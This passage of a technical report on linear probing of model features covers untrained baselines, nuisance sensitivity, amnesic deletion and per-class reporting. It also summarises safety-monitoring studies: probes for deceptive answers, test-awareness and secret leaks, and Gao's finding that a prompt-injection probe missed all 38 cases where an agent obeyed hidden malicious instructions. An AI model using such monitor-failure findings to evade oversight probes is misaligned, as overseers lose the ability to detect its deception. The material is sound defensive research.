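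Code length also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, ELMo's first contextual layer reached 97.8% accuracy and an untrained replacement reached 95.7%. Their code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, compared with 462,000 for the embeddings alone. Random layers on top of trained embeddings therefore achieved over three-fifths of the trained layer's saving, so some of what looks like learned use of context may come from just mixing in the neighbouring words.

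Hewitt and colleagues point out that using description length still requires choosing a type of probe, but it has an advantage for rare classes. If a class has a prevalence of 1%, a probe that ignores the features needs 6.6 bits for each rare label and 0.014 for each common one, so the rare class accounts for about four-fifths of the total code length. A probe that learns to find the rare class can shorten the code a lot while hardly changing overall accuracy. However, the first blocks may contain no rare examples, and the code length may then depend heavily on the order of the data.

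### Wide random features

A linear probe is not a complete defence against untrained features, because a wide enough random network can make almost any smooth property linearly decodable. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why, building on a 2007 result by Rahimi and Recht. Suppose a property $v(x)$, such as an object's position, can be written as an average over all possible random features $\psi_\omega$, each with some weight $\beta(\omega)$:

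$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big].$$

In a network with $d$ random features, giving each feature the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ produces a linear probe whose output is a sample average. The probe's expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, even if no feature specifically represents position.

They used a simulation to test how wide a network needs to be. They took points in a square and used 256 random cosine waves to turn each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers. A small network processed these numbers, and they trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates. With random weights, the probe already explained nearly all the variance in the coordinates ($R^2$ close to 1) at a width of about 100, well below the 768 or more dimensions of most models in this report.

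### Three tests of how the features are arranged

Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of representation that probing can't distinguish. In one, the properties of interest account for most of the variation in the features, which form a nearly flat sheet. In the other, the properties are linearly decodable but make up a small part of a large, curved structure. They propose three tests.

The first is reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the properties $v$ from the features $z$, while the reverse probe predicts the features from the properties:

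$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - (Av + c)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \mathbb{E}z\rVert^2},$$

with $A$ and $c$ chosen to make the error as small as possible. If two of 100 feature dimensions hold the two properties, and the other 98 vary just as much for unrelated reasons, the ordinary probe is perfect but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.02.

| Simulated network, width 1,024 | Ordinary $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
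|---|---|---|
| Trained to report the coordinates, weights penalized | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained to report the coordinates, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 |

Because low-variance directions need large probe weights, the penalty pushes the network to give the coordinates more of the variance.

Reverse $R^2$ can't exceed the share of the features' variance in their top $r$ principal directions, because a linear function of $r$ properties can vary in at most $r$ directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the fraction of this limit that a model reaches.

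The second test, spectral concentration, measures how well the properties align with those top directions. It rescales the directions to equal variance, then averages how much of each can be predicted linearly from the properties. The third test trains a probe under one condition and evaluates it under another, for example on pictures drawn in a different style. Neither test separates the simulated networks as clearly at large widths. Spectral concentration for random weights rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024, and random networks also came close to the trained networks' scores on the third test.

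To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 simple scenes of people and animals, half in each of two styles, and probed for the positions of the figures. On the classification token of a mid-sized DINOv3 model, the ordinary probe had an $R^2$ of 0.88. An untrained copy of the model scored 0.33 with the same penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a penalty tuned by cross-validation, so a badly chosen penalty can make an untrained baseline look much weaker than it is. Reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. In one of the styles, these values were 35% and 5% of the ceiling.

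In the style test, which used averaged patch tokens, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Correlation can overstate accuracy because it ignores errors of scale. Even after the predictions were rescaled for the new style, the trained model's probe explained only 16% of the variance in one direction of transfer and 31% in the other, compared with 1% and 2% for the untrained model's probe.

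All six pretrained vision transformers in the study had a higher reverse $R^2$ on these scenes than their untrained copies. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the two models tested reached 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for their untrained copies. The results were less consistent on three standard sets of computer-generated or laboratory images. On two of them, the trained model did better under ordinary probing but had a lower reverse $R^2$, partly because the untrained features varied in only a few directions.

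Ordinary and reverse scores can also move in opposite directions within one family of models. From the smallest DINOv3 model tested to the largest, ordinary $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger model may represent more things besides position, which is not a defect in a general-purpose model. The larger model is still the better choice for someone who only wants to predict positions.

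A faithful representation can still have a low reverse score, because these tests measure only linear relationships. Suppose a model represents a compass direction as a point on a circle, and nothing else affects its features. The direction then determines the features completely, but predicting them linearly from the angle in degrees gives a reverse $R^2$ of only 0.30.

Rare classes also tend to score low, however well a model represents them. A class with prevalence $\pi$ accounts for a variance of $\pi(1-\pi)D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between its average features and those of everything else. For the same $D$, this variance is about 25 times smaller at a prevalence of 1% than at 50%, so comparing reverse scores fairly between classes requires samples in which the classes have the same prevalence.

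## Does the probe read the intended property, and does the model use it?

High probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from a model's features, but not that the probe's score measures only that property or that the model uses it. Suppose a linear probe on a language model's features can tell biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses almost perfectly. The score may still partly measure the person's gender, which one can test by changing the input and seeing how the score changes. The model also may not rely on occupation when it predicts the next word, and testing that requires changing the features and seeing how the model's output changes.

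### A perfect probe can measure two things

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for why accuracy can't show what a score measures. Let $T$ be the target, 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse. Let $N$ be a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it, here 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. One probe gives the score $T$ and another gives $T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the scores are:

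| | Male surgeon | Female surgeon | Male nurse | Female nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $T + 0.4N$ | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Under the second probe, every surgeon scores at least 1 and every nurse at most $\alpha$, so both probes rank all surgeons above all nurses and have an AUROC of 1. But changing "he" to "she" in a biography changes only the second probe's score. With real, noisy features, such a probe would make most of its mistakes on female surgeons and male nurses, whose scores are only $1 - \alpha$ apart.

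Klein measured this sensitivity directly by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed. The measure is how far the probe's score moved, on average, towards the class that usually occurs with the new nuisance value, as a share of the average gap between the two classes' scores. In the table, it would be 40%.

The experiments used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair, Klein fitted 70 probes per model at seven layers, using three fitting methods with various settings. The nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. This is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. A language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, while people wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews. Two language models then judged every edit, and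 Klein counted only the edits that both accepted.

The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The number of such probes is in brackets.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% (65) | 11–33% (61) |
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 54–83% (9) | 25–63% (8) |
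| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Writer mentions themselves | 11–22% (27) | 6–25% (49) |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Contains a negation | 3–12% (45) | 2–11% (60) |

For the biographies, someone choosing among 65 equally accurate Qwen probes could pick one whose score moves 9% of the way from nurse to surgeon when only the gender changes, or one whose score moves 42%. As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved scores by only 1–6%. The restaurant figures are less certain because they come from only 86 accepted edits.

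A probe's AUROC did not predict its nuisance sensitivity, with rank correlations between the two ranging from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target does not reveal this sensitivity either. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the most accurate restaurant probes all moved by 84–119% of the class gap, as they should, but their sensitivity to food ranged from about zero to 89%.

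A probe that reads a nuisance property instead of the target can still have a high AUROC, because cases where the two differ are rare. If the nuisance matches the target in 90% of each class, pairs in which both examples are mismatched make up only 1% of the positive-negative pairs that AUROC compares. The best Qwen probe for service had an AUROC of 0.966, but on reviews where the opinions of food and service disagreed, the most accurate probes scored between 0.44 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. Overall accuracy can likewise be high even when a probe fails on a rare class.

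### How the nuisance gets into the weights

A simple model that Klein simulated helps to explain these results. The features are

$$z = Tu + Nv + \text{noise},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Let $\rho$ be the share of training examples in each class whose nuisance matches the target. The simplest probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights, which here is $u + (2\rho - 1)v$. Its nuisance sensitivity works out to

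$$\frac{c + (2\rho - 1)}{1 + (2\rho - 1)\,c}.$$

If the two directions are perpendicular and $\rho = 0.9$, the sensitivity is 0.8. In the simulation, all the ordinary fitting methods gave about 0.75. When $\rho = 0.5$, the target and nuisance are unrelated in the training data, and the sensitivity is $c$. Balancing the training data therefore removes the sensitivity caused by correlation, but not the sensitivity caused by overlapping directions.

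The real probes roughly followed this pattern. After training on decorrelated data, the most accurate probes shifted by no more than 8% of the class gap on average for the biographies and product reviews. On the restaurant reviews, the Qwen probes still shifted by 2–28%. The directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 there, so a probe for one almost inevitably picks up some of the other. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. In one comparison, the average shift was 7%, but the average absolute shift was 25%.

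A probe's sensitivity to a feature seems to depend on the feature's correlation with sentiment in the probe's own training set, rather than in ordinary reviews. In ordinary product reviews, writers mention themselves about equally often whether they liked the product or not, while negations are about twice as common in negative reviews. But when Klein trained probes on samples with the same 90% correlation for both features, the probes were more sensitive to self-reference (a median of 12–17%) than to negation (5–6%). The negation figure is less reliable, because changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but may also make the opinion stronger, and two further language models judged 12–22% of the accepted negation edits to be faulty.

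### Choosing a probe with the nuisance in mind

If the development data have labels for the nuisance, one can choose the probe with the best AUROC on mismatched examples, such as female surgeons and male nurses. One can also remove the average difference between men and women within each occupation from the features before fitting the probe. Klein tried both, and this table gives the resulting nuisance sensitivity for Qwen.

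| | Chosen by ordinary AUROC | Chosen on mismatched examples | Same, with nuisance-removed probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 22% | 13% | 3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 69% | 54% | 34% |
| Product reviews, self-reference | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Product reviews, negation | 4% | 4% | 0% |

The method lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. But it needs enough mismatched examples, which are hard to get for a rare class. If a class has 50 labelled examples and the nuisance matches in 90% of them, only five are mismatched. The method also protects only against a nuisance that someone has thought of. *Decodability Is Not Validity* therefore treats passing these tests as necessary evidence, not proof, that a probe measures the right thing.

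It may be unrealistic to expect a probe to read only its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained a probe under the most favourable possible conditions for learning only the intended concept, and the probe still gave some weight to other features.

Correcting for a nuisance can also add error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to use probes to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe will use anything that separates the suspect questions from the comparison set, including topic and style, so Braun subtracted an estimate of the separation that surface differences could explain. On real models, that estimate varied more between random splits than the quantity it was meant to correct. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the study's one significant result from $0.0075$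 to $0.0745$.

The nuisance variable can be hard to spot. Researchers sometimes probe a model partway through its written reasoning to predict its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the probe may instead track what the model is about to write next, which isn't always its final answer.

### The wording of the prompt

Some probes are built by contrasting two sets of prompts instead of by training on labelled texts. To study whether models can recognize when someone is testing them, researchers have compared a model's average features on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the model's score is how well this direction separates new examples. Two research groups compared these scores across models and disagreed about whether they rise or fall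 with model size.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tried all 36 pairs with identical task text. Two directions from the same pair of prompts, computed on different halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompt could move this correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Both earlier results fell within the range Noël found.

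The correlation for each pair of prompts is probably not noise, even though it covers only four models. It was much the same on separate halves of the test items, and both positive and negative correlations appeared again in two other families of models. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The models' ranking changed with the prompts, so testing more items would barely improve reliability. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the usual design with one pair of prompts scored 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

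The size of these effects depends partly on which prompts Noël wrote. Models may still be able to recognize a test, since about 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the prompts. But the results show that a score from a single pair of prompts is a poor basis for comparing models, because the wording affects the score and a single pair doesn't show by how much.

### Decoding a property that the model had no use for

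Even a probe that measures the right property can't show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task where the property could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 in all, so tense carried no information about the answer. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would score 50%.

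For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Results were similar for the other networks, and for probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. With random starting embeddings, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance. These probes had a hidden layer, so they were more flexible than a linear probe.

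Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial version of the task in which the correct answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although less well when the network was smaller. Networks evidently don't discard information just because their task doesn't need it, particularly when they have spare capacity. The untrained networks discussed earlier also retain information, even though they have no task.

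### Removing the property and watching the model

A more direct test is to remove the property from the features and let the model carry on. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT and six grammatical and semantic properties. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions that it used. For a direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing the features $z$ with

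$$z' = z - (w \cdot z)\,w .$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered features to BERT's output layer and checked how well it still predicted words.

Deleting any large set of directions can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. If deleting random directions does as much harm, the test gives no evidence that the property matters.

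Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests with more precise ways of removing a property. One of these, mean projection, deletes one direction for each class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Before any deletion, this was about 94%, which is high because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

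| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Repeated deletion | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | | |
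| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | | |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | | |

Removing the phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's word predictions, even though a probe could find the boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to say much about a correlation, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the researchers deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions for grammatical relations and only 22 for the ends of phrases. The phrase boundaries are still a clear example of information that was easy to decode but that the output layer didn't need. BERT may well use it earlier, because word-prediction accuracy fell when the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the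 middle layers.

The large drops in the third column are hard to interpret. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the repeated deletion, removing random directions caused larger drops than removing the targeted ones, both for grammatical relations and for the 45 tags. In both cases they had deleted more than 760 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves almost nothing.

Mean projection removed only 41 and 45 directions for these properties, and new probes then did little better than guessing. It still reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4% for the 45 tags, while random deletion had almost no effect. This is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on part of speech, but the loss is 29 points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

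An average over all words also hides large differences between classes. When Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12-tag information in the version with hidden words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

### Deleting one direction doesn't remove the property

As a quicker test, many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found and judge whether the model needs the property by how much its accuracy drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting that direction usually fails to remove the property at all.

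Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice, so that its features are $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second copy without loss. If the model's later layers use only the second copy, the model's accuracy won't change, however much it depends on $y$.

To find out how often this happens, Jiang trained small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even (parity), combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Each combination of network type and task had four random seeds, for 60 networks in all. After Jiang deleted one probe direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy came within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 networks.

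Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The measure was the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that it lost:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}} .$$

On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had cost at most 4.9%, which would suggest that the networks hardly used the information. Deleting the whole subspace cost 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while random subspaces cost less than 4%. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two networks on parity, so the contrast may not always be this stark.)

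Comparing the result with the removal of random dimensions matters most when many dimensions are removed. On the bracket task, removing 100 targeted dimensions of a transformer's 128 reduced performance by 93%, but removing 100 random dimensions reduced it by 59%. Removing 32 targeted dimensions reduced performance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random ones, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the property.

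In larger pretrained models, even 256 deletions often left probes above chance. Jiang fine-tuned two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Deletion reduced their performance by 71% and 89%, compared with 1–2% when random subspaces were deleted. But across the parity and bracket tasks, probes fell to chance in only four of 16 runs, so complete removal might have reduced performance further. The results also varied a lot between seeds.

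*Refit the Probe* concludes that a single deletion can't show whether the model needed the property, whether the resulting drop is large or small. This is clearly right about small drops. A large drop can't show that the model needed the property, because the information is still there in another form. But if deleting a random direction with similar variance does no harm, a large drop is some evidence that the model was using the deleted direction, which is often what researchers want to know.

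The opposite can also happen. In one Mamba network trained on parity, a new probe scored 51.4% after 23 deletions, where chance is 50%, but the network's own accuracy didn't fall. The network must have been able to solve the task without a linearly readable answer at that layer.

### Causal tests make mistakes too

Every test of this kind assumes that the change to the features affects the intended property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption for BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", for example, the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers altered whether the features represented the subject as singular or plural, then used separate probes to see whether the change was complete and whether it had also affected how the features represented the number of the other noun.

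Methods that changed the property more completely also tended to alter other properties more, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that switched singular to plural were much more reliable than methods that tried to remove the property. Canby and colleagues use this result to defend causal tests in general, since critics had mostly studied removal. But their check also depends on probes, and it would mean little if those probes confused the two nouns. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the probes on data where whether one noun was singular or plural was unrelated to whether the other was.

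If the directions for two properties have a cosine of $c$, deleting one also removes a share $c^2$ of the other's squared length. The directions for food and service in the restaurant reviews have cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so deleting one would remove 42–69% of the other's squared length. Deleting the service direction could therefore make a model that used only the opinion of the food appear to depend on the opinion of the service.

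A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the model's answers with parts that have little or no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split up the direction of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting shared components changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting components that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random components changed 1%.

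Part of this gap arises because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared components for their effect on the output. When they chose the components on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the shared ones changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones changed 8.5%. Since random components changed only 1%, many of the probe-only components probably affect the model.

Decodability and causal effect can also peak at different layers. On the bracket task, the probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes one model in which a probe was equally accurate at every layer while the causal effect was concentrated in a few. In another model, decodability was concentrated in certain layers, but deleting one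 direction had no effect. Given the results of *Refit the Probe*, that lack of effect is weak evidence about whether the model needed the information.

### When decodability is enough

People often use probes without making any claim about what the model does with the information. A biologist who uses a frozen model to label cells, for example, needs accurate labels and has no reason to care whether the model used cell type during training. Ravichander and colleagues accept this use of probing but object to treating probe accuracy as evidence of how a model performs its task.

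Choosing a probe by its causal effect can yield a worse detector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used directions from the same model both to detect a behaviour and to steer the model towards it. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was best for detection, but the difference between class means was best for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim. Someone who wants to detect deception should therefore test probes on detection, preferably with data unlike the training set.

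A detector still has to measure the intended property if the nuisance might change. If most of the labelled examples of a rare cell type came from one hospital, a probe could learn to recognize that hospital's equipment. It would do well on new cells from the same hospital but might fail on cells from other hospitals.

Low decodability is sometimes informative too. Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This is too strong for a linear probe, since later layers can use information that no linear probe can read, as the Mamba network on parity may have done. The argument is even weaker for a rare class with only a handful of labelled examples.

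## How should per-class probe results be measured and reported?

For each class, a report should give recall with a confidence interval, the number of labelled examples used to measure it, and precision at a stated prevalence. An average over classes can't replace these figures. A rare class may have so few test examples that its recall is uncertain by 15 percentage points either way, and a precision of 99% on balanced data can fall below 10% in use, where the class is much rarer.

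### Fit the probe on more than one class balance

Suppose a rare class has 50 labelled examples and a common one has 5,000. A probe fitted on all of them shows how well the features work with the data as they are. If it misclassifies most test examples of the rare class, the cause could be low prevalence, too few labels or the features themselves. Two more sets of predictions on the same test examples help distinguish these causes.

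Subtracting the log prevalence from the first probe's logits removes most of the effect of prevalence, but the rare class still has fewer labels. A second probe, fitted on 50 examples of every class, removes that difference. If the rare class still has much lower recall than the others, it is probably harder to separate in these features. The second probe uses only 1% of the common examples, so it is best fitted on several random draws, and its overall accuracy may understate what the features can do.

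In *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues checked whether uneven class sizes affected their comparison of 31 image models on classes outside the usual 1,000 of ImageNet. They refitted some of the probes on 732 training images per class. Accuracy fell, but their conclusions stayed the same, probably because the original imbalance was mild.

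Comparing results from balanced and long-tailed training sets can also show how much accuracy fixing the imbalance could add. De Alvis and Seneviratne describe relative accuracy, which is a method's balanced accuracy after long-tailed training divided by the best result from balanced training. One method scored 57.3% on ImageNet-LT, with a relative accuracy of 92.6%. The best result from balanced training was therefore about 61.9%, so the imbalance accounts for only about 5 of the 43 points between the method's accuracy and 100%.

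### Plot recall against the number of labels

A plot of each class's recall against its number of labelled examples shows whether the rare classes do worse as a group. It can't show that scarcity is the reason, since classes of equal size also differ in difficulty. Testing the effect of scarcity requires a learning curve for each class of interest, which comes from refitting the probe with, for instance, 5, 10, 20 and 40 of the class's examples, using several random draws at each size. A curve that is still rising at the largest size suggests that more labels would help.

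The shape of the curve varies a lot between classes. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect three properties of conversations with language models, using 10 to 590 artificial examples and eight draws per size. To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}},$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ and $U$ are the levels where the curve starts and ends, and $k$ sets its steepness. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement. Its median was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations and also for harmful replies, but 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instructions.

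Most of this difference came from how much the examples of each property varied. When training and test examples were of the same kind, the median half-gain size was only 7 to 11 for all three properties. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. If a rare class has known subtypes, the report should therefore give the number of labelled examples of each.

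The report should also state whether the number of common examples changes with the number of rare ones. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, when there were 1 to 10 spam emails, keeping all 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised recall by 9 points at a false-positive rate of 1%. On text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, keeping all the ordinary emails lowered recall by 3 points.

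### Choose thresholds on validation data

A threshold chosen on the training examples is unreliable because the probe has already fitted their noise, and choosing the threshold on the test set makes the result look better than it will be in use. With very few rare examples, one can set the threshold from common examples alone by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied AI agents that another agent pressed to reveal a secret. Before each call, meaning each time the target model was about to write something, a linear probe on the model's features was used to flag calls that would leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes where nobody asked for the secret. In a separate trial, a threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes should have raised a false alarm in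 5% of episodes without a leak, but it did so in 29% of new ones.

Choosing a threshold on separate data still requires enough negative examples. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent negatives. The actual false-positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of those examples came from the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of all negatives, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this probability below 5% requires at least 59 negatives for $\alpha = 5\%$, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

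Gao (2026) applied this rule in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in its data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, where a case is up to ten attempts at one task. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. For two other probes, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases produced them in 19% and 20%, a sign that the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds.

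### How uncertain is a rare class's recall?

Dong and Zhong's multiple sclerosis data had 34 test cells of the type oligodendrocyte C. If a probe gets 17 of them right, its measured recall is 50%, but its recall on new cells could be quite different. The 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For a measured recall $\hat r$ on $n$ examples, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

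| Correct | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 17 of 34 | 50% | 34–66% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | 47–53% |

The more familiar interval, $\hat r \pm z\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, would give 100% with no uncertainty for the five examples in the top row.

Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 380 test examples of the class. At a prevalence of 1%, a random test set would need 38,000 examples to contain that many, so it is usually better to add rare examples. This doesn't bias recall, which depends only on examples of the class itself, but one then has to calculate precision for the real prevalence.

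The formula also assumes the examples are independent. The 34 cells came from at most 12 patients, and cells from one patient tend to resemble each other, so the true interval is probably wider. Resampling whole patients instead of cells accounts for this.

### Why more seeds don't help much

Many papers report an average over random seeds. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026), for example, reports balanced accuracy for linear probes on medical images, averaged over five seeds. The spread between seeds shows how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on the choice of test examples, because every seed uses the same ones.

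Let $q$ be the probability, over seeds, that the probe classifies a particular test example correctly. If seeds affect each example independently, the variance of the average recall over $S$ seeds is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{nS} .$$

More seeds reduce only the second term. If $q$ is 0.9 for half of 34 cells and 0.1 for the other half, the standard error is 8.6 points with one seed, 7.2 with five and 6.9 with infinitely many.

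Sariyildiz and colleagues found that accuracy over 1,000 classes usually had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points between seeds. But each class had about 50 test images, so a measured recall of 50% for any one class would have a confidence interval of 37–63%.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better, so choosing on test data would have made the probes look better than they were.

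### The worst of many classes

The measured gap between the best and worst classes exaggerates how unequal they are. If 100 classes all have a true recall of 80% and 50 test examples each, sampling error alone will produce a gap of about 28 points on average, with the lowest measured recall at about 65% and the highest at about 93%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every common measure of differences between groups that they tested. They propose a correction for the variance between groups. If $V$ is the variance of the measured recalls and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ is the estimated sampling variance for class $k$, then

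$$\hat V_{\text{true}} = \max\!\Big(0,\; V - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\sigma_k^2\Big).$$

In the example above, $V$ is about 0.0032 on average, and so is the sampling variance, which leaves roughly zero.

Bootstrapping, which recomputes a score on repeated random samples of the test data, adds a second round of sampling error, so the correction for sampling error has to be about twice as large. In simulations by Lum and colleagues of 100 groups with the same true performance, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, while intervals with the doubled correction contained it over 99% of the time.

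To study the worst class itself, one can identify it on half of the test data and measure its recall on the other half.

### What each score hides

The same probe can look good or bad for a rare class depending on the score.

| Score | Changes with test prevalence? | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | No | False alarms, since labelling everything as rare gives 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | No | Low precision, and which class is failing |
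| Macro-F1 | Yes | Whether recall or precision is low, and for which class |
| AUROC | No | A badly placed threshold, and false alarms among the highest scores |
| AUPRC | Yes | A badly placed threshold, and rare examples far down the ranking |

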